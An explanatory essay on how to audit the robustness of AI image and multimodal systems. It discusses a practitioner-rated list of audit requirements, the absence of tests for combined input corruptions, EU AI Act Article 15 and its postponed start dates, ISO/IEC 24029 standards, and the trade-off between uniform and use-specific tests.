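An audit ends with a judgement on whether the evidence supports a particular claim, so an auditor has to do more than describe a test. Owotogbe and colleagues compiled a list of what such audits should cover. They selected 74 papers from 2,890 search records and derived 43 requirements from those papers. In July and August 2026, 128 practitioners rated each requirement and could add comments. In response to the comments, the researchers refined much of the wording and added a 44th requirement, on models, data and services from outside suppliers.

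The list is based on the form of claim described at the beginning, which specifies a system, the behaviour it must maintain, the condition and the acceptance criterion. For example, a proper claim about a system that marks photographs of handwritten exam answers would be that version 2 gives the same mark as the teachers on at least 95% of answers when a photograph has motion blur of a stated length.

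Suppose the system agrees with the teachers on 98% of answers in clean photographs, 96% in blurred ones and 96% in dim ones. It meets the 95% criterion under each change alone. For photographs that are both blurred and dim, the additive and multiplicative baselines both predict about 94%, which would fail. The form allows a claim about both changes together, but an auditor can't derive it from the separate claims about blur and dim light.

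The list calls for standard metrics and definitions where they exist, so that results can be compared between systems and audits. Auditors should state what they measured, how, under which conditions and what result they would accept. The list also calls for a shared vocabulary, which image benchmarks need because "relative robustness" has two formulas and "adversarial" sometimes describes random damage.

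None of the 44 requirements calls for a test with two or more changes to the same input, although several come close. Auditors must define which disturbances they cover and justify what they exclude. They would therefore have to defend leaving out combinations, but only if they thought of combinations as exclusions. They must also use complementary methods where one kind of test is not enough. Separate corruption and attack tests would satisfy that requirement, even if no image was both corrupted and attacked.

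Auditors who use several methods have to explain how the results together support their conclusion. They would therefore have to justify a plain average of corruption and attack scores, but they are not required to test corruptions and attacks jointly.

The closest wording appears in a requirement about failures caused by interactions between parts of a system, such as the model, other software, an outside service and users. Auditors must state which of these interactions they could not test. The same rule would work well for changes to an input. An interaction can also change the input, for example when a phone app sharpens a grainy photograph before the model receives it.

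The list may omit joint conditions partly because of how Owotogbe and colleagues searched. They looked for papers that mention practitioners, developers or similar groups, and also interviews or surveys. Studies of combined damage rarely involve either, so the search would tend to miss them. Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge that it may have under-represented technical robustness research. The omission is therefore weak evidence that experts consider combinations unimportant.

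Practitioners' approval is also weak evidence that the requirements work, because some of them are hard to disagree with. For example, 87.5% of respondents agreed that auditors should check the quality of their data. Overall, about 81% of the ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree", and agreement reached at least 75% for 41 of the 43 requirements rated.

Only 42 of the 128 respondents had taken part in a robustness audit or assessment, 40% had less than a year's experience of assessing or auditing robustness, and 57% were aged 18 to 24. About 8% of the 1,720 people invited replied.

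The researchers say that agreement does not show that audits improve when auditors follow the list, or that different auditors would reach the same conclusion. They suggest giving several auditors the same system and comparing the tests they choose and the problems they find. Such a trial could also show whether any of them would think to test combined conditions without being told to.

### What Article 15 requires, and from when

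Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems with an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to ensure they perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. If a system continues to learn after it goes on sale, the provider must also limit the risk that the system's biased outputs influence its later learning. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

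High-risk uses include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement, border management and safety components in some regulated products. The exam-marking system would probably count, but an app that describes holiday photographs probably would not, even if it used the same multimodal model, because whether the article applies depends on the system's use.

The article gives no metric, no threshold and no list of conditions to test. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues argue in *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) that this leaves providers with little idea how to demonstrate compliance. The vagueness is partly deliberate, because the same text has to cover every kind of high-risk system. The Act leaves the technical detail to standards, and the Commission is supposed to encourage others to develop benchmarks and ways to measure robustness.

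Article 15 does not mention combined conditions. It covers errors and faults under robustness, and attacks, including adversarial examples, under cybersecurity. A provider could therefore test the two separately without ever testing adversarial attacks on noisy images.

The Act's rules on risk management offer a better argument for combined tests, because they require providers to identify and evaluate foreseeable risks. If it is foreseeable that students will send photographs that are both dim and blurred, a regulator could reasonably ask how the system handles them. But that is an interpretation of general wording, and a provider could dispute it.

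The requirement does not apply yet. Article 15 was due to take effect for high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). According to Leaseurope, a European leasing industry body, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products.

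Legislators agreed to the delay because providers needed standards first, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, which covered the provisional deal. These are harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one can generally presume that it meets the legal requirement the standard covers, so the contents of the standards will largely determine which tests providers run.

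The development of EU standards for AI was still under scrutiny in late November 2026. Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, called on the European Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The main international documents on robustness are the ISO/IEC 24029 series on neural networks. Part 1 is a technical report that surveys assessment methods, and Part 2 covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check a network's behaviour. Tamponi and colleagues described Part 1 as the only international robustness standard that the EU had adopted as of November 2025. Part 3, which they expected to contain tests and metrics, was still in development. They doubt that one more document can cover every use, and they object that the series leaves out other kinds of AI. The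 second objection matters less for large multimodal models, which are neural networks.

Part 1 reportedly defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances. Taken literally, this definition covers every combination of noise, occlusion and attack, but it is impossible to meet because it would also require a model to maintain performance on a completely black picture.

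### Uniform tests or tests for each use

Tamponi and colleagues want standards that vary with how a system is used. They argue that robustness has no fixed meaning until someone specifies which part of performance must stay stable and under which changes.

Which errors are acceptable and which changes a system must handle depend on the application. A filter that selects videos for children should let through as few harmful ones as possible, even if it blocks some harmless ones. A shop looking for thieves may prefer false alarms to missed thefts. The same three-point drop in accuracy could therefore be tolerable or serious, depending on which errors cause it. A system that reads medical scans may have to handle different scanners, patient sizes and radiation doses. Attacks are a crucial concern for self-driving cars but not necessarily for an epidemiologist who forecasts the spread of a virus.

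The proposed guidance has several layers. General standards would set shared principles and terms, while field-specific standards would identify the relevant risks and guide the choice of tests. A public repository would collect benchmarks and good practice. Providers could propose new methods for it, and its guidance could change faster than a formal standard.

Combined conditions strengthen their argument. The changes that occur together depend heavily on the use. Drones encounter rain and sensor noise together, as in UAV-C, while photographs of exam papers are more likely to combine shadow, blur and compression. No standard could reasonably require every possible pair, so somebody who knows the application has to choose which to test.

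One argument for uniform tests is that providers who choose their own could report only favorable results. In *VLM-RobustBench*, heavy JPEG compression barely affects Qwen3-VL's performance, but enlarging the image severely reduces it. The provider of such a model could report the compression result, truthfully describe the model as robust to heavy compression, and leave out resizing. A common list of tests would prevent this and make results comparable, unlike the conflicting ones for "compression" in MLLM-IC and *VLM-RobustBench*.

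In the audit survey, 106 of the 128 respondents agreed that audits should use standard metrics, but 14 disagreed, more than for any other requirement. In their comments, some valued standard metrics and procedures for making assessments reproducible. Others warned against demanding identical tools everywhere or overburdening low-risk systems. One wanted standards to keep results comparable without holding back new methods.

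A fixed list of corruptions makes results comparable, but developers can train for it, as they did with the top model on CARBEN's leaderboard. If a legal standard specified 15 corruptions at known strengths, providers would have a strong reason to train on exactly those, and good scores would then be weaker evidence of robustness to other kinds of damage.

The two positions are closer than they look. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend common rules for how to support a robustness claim, with tests and thresholds that vary by use. The general layer in *Lost in Vagueness* has much the same role as those common rules. The remaining dispute is whether some tests should be compulsory for everyone.

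A small compulsory set of single conditions with exact settings seems worthwhile, because separate scores are comparable only if everyone runs the same tests. Each field could then add the combinations its users are likely to meet. Someone independent of the providers should choose those combinations. The proposed repository would accept methods from the companies that have to pass the tests, and they have an obvious interest in suggesting combinations their systems already handle well.
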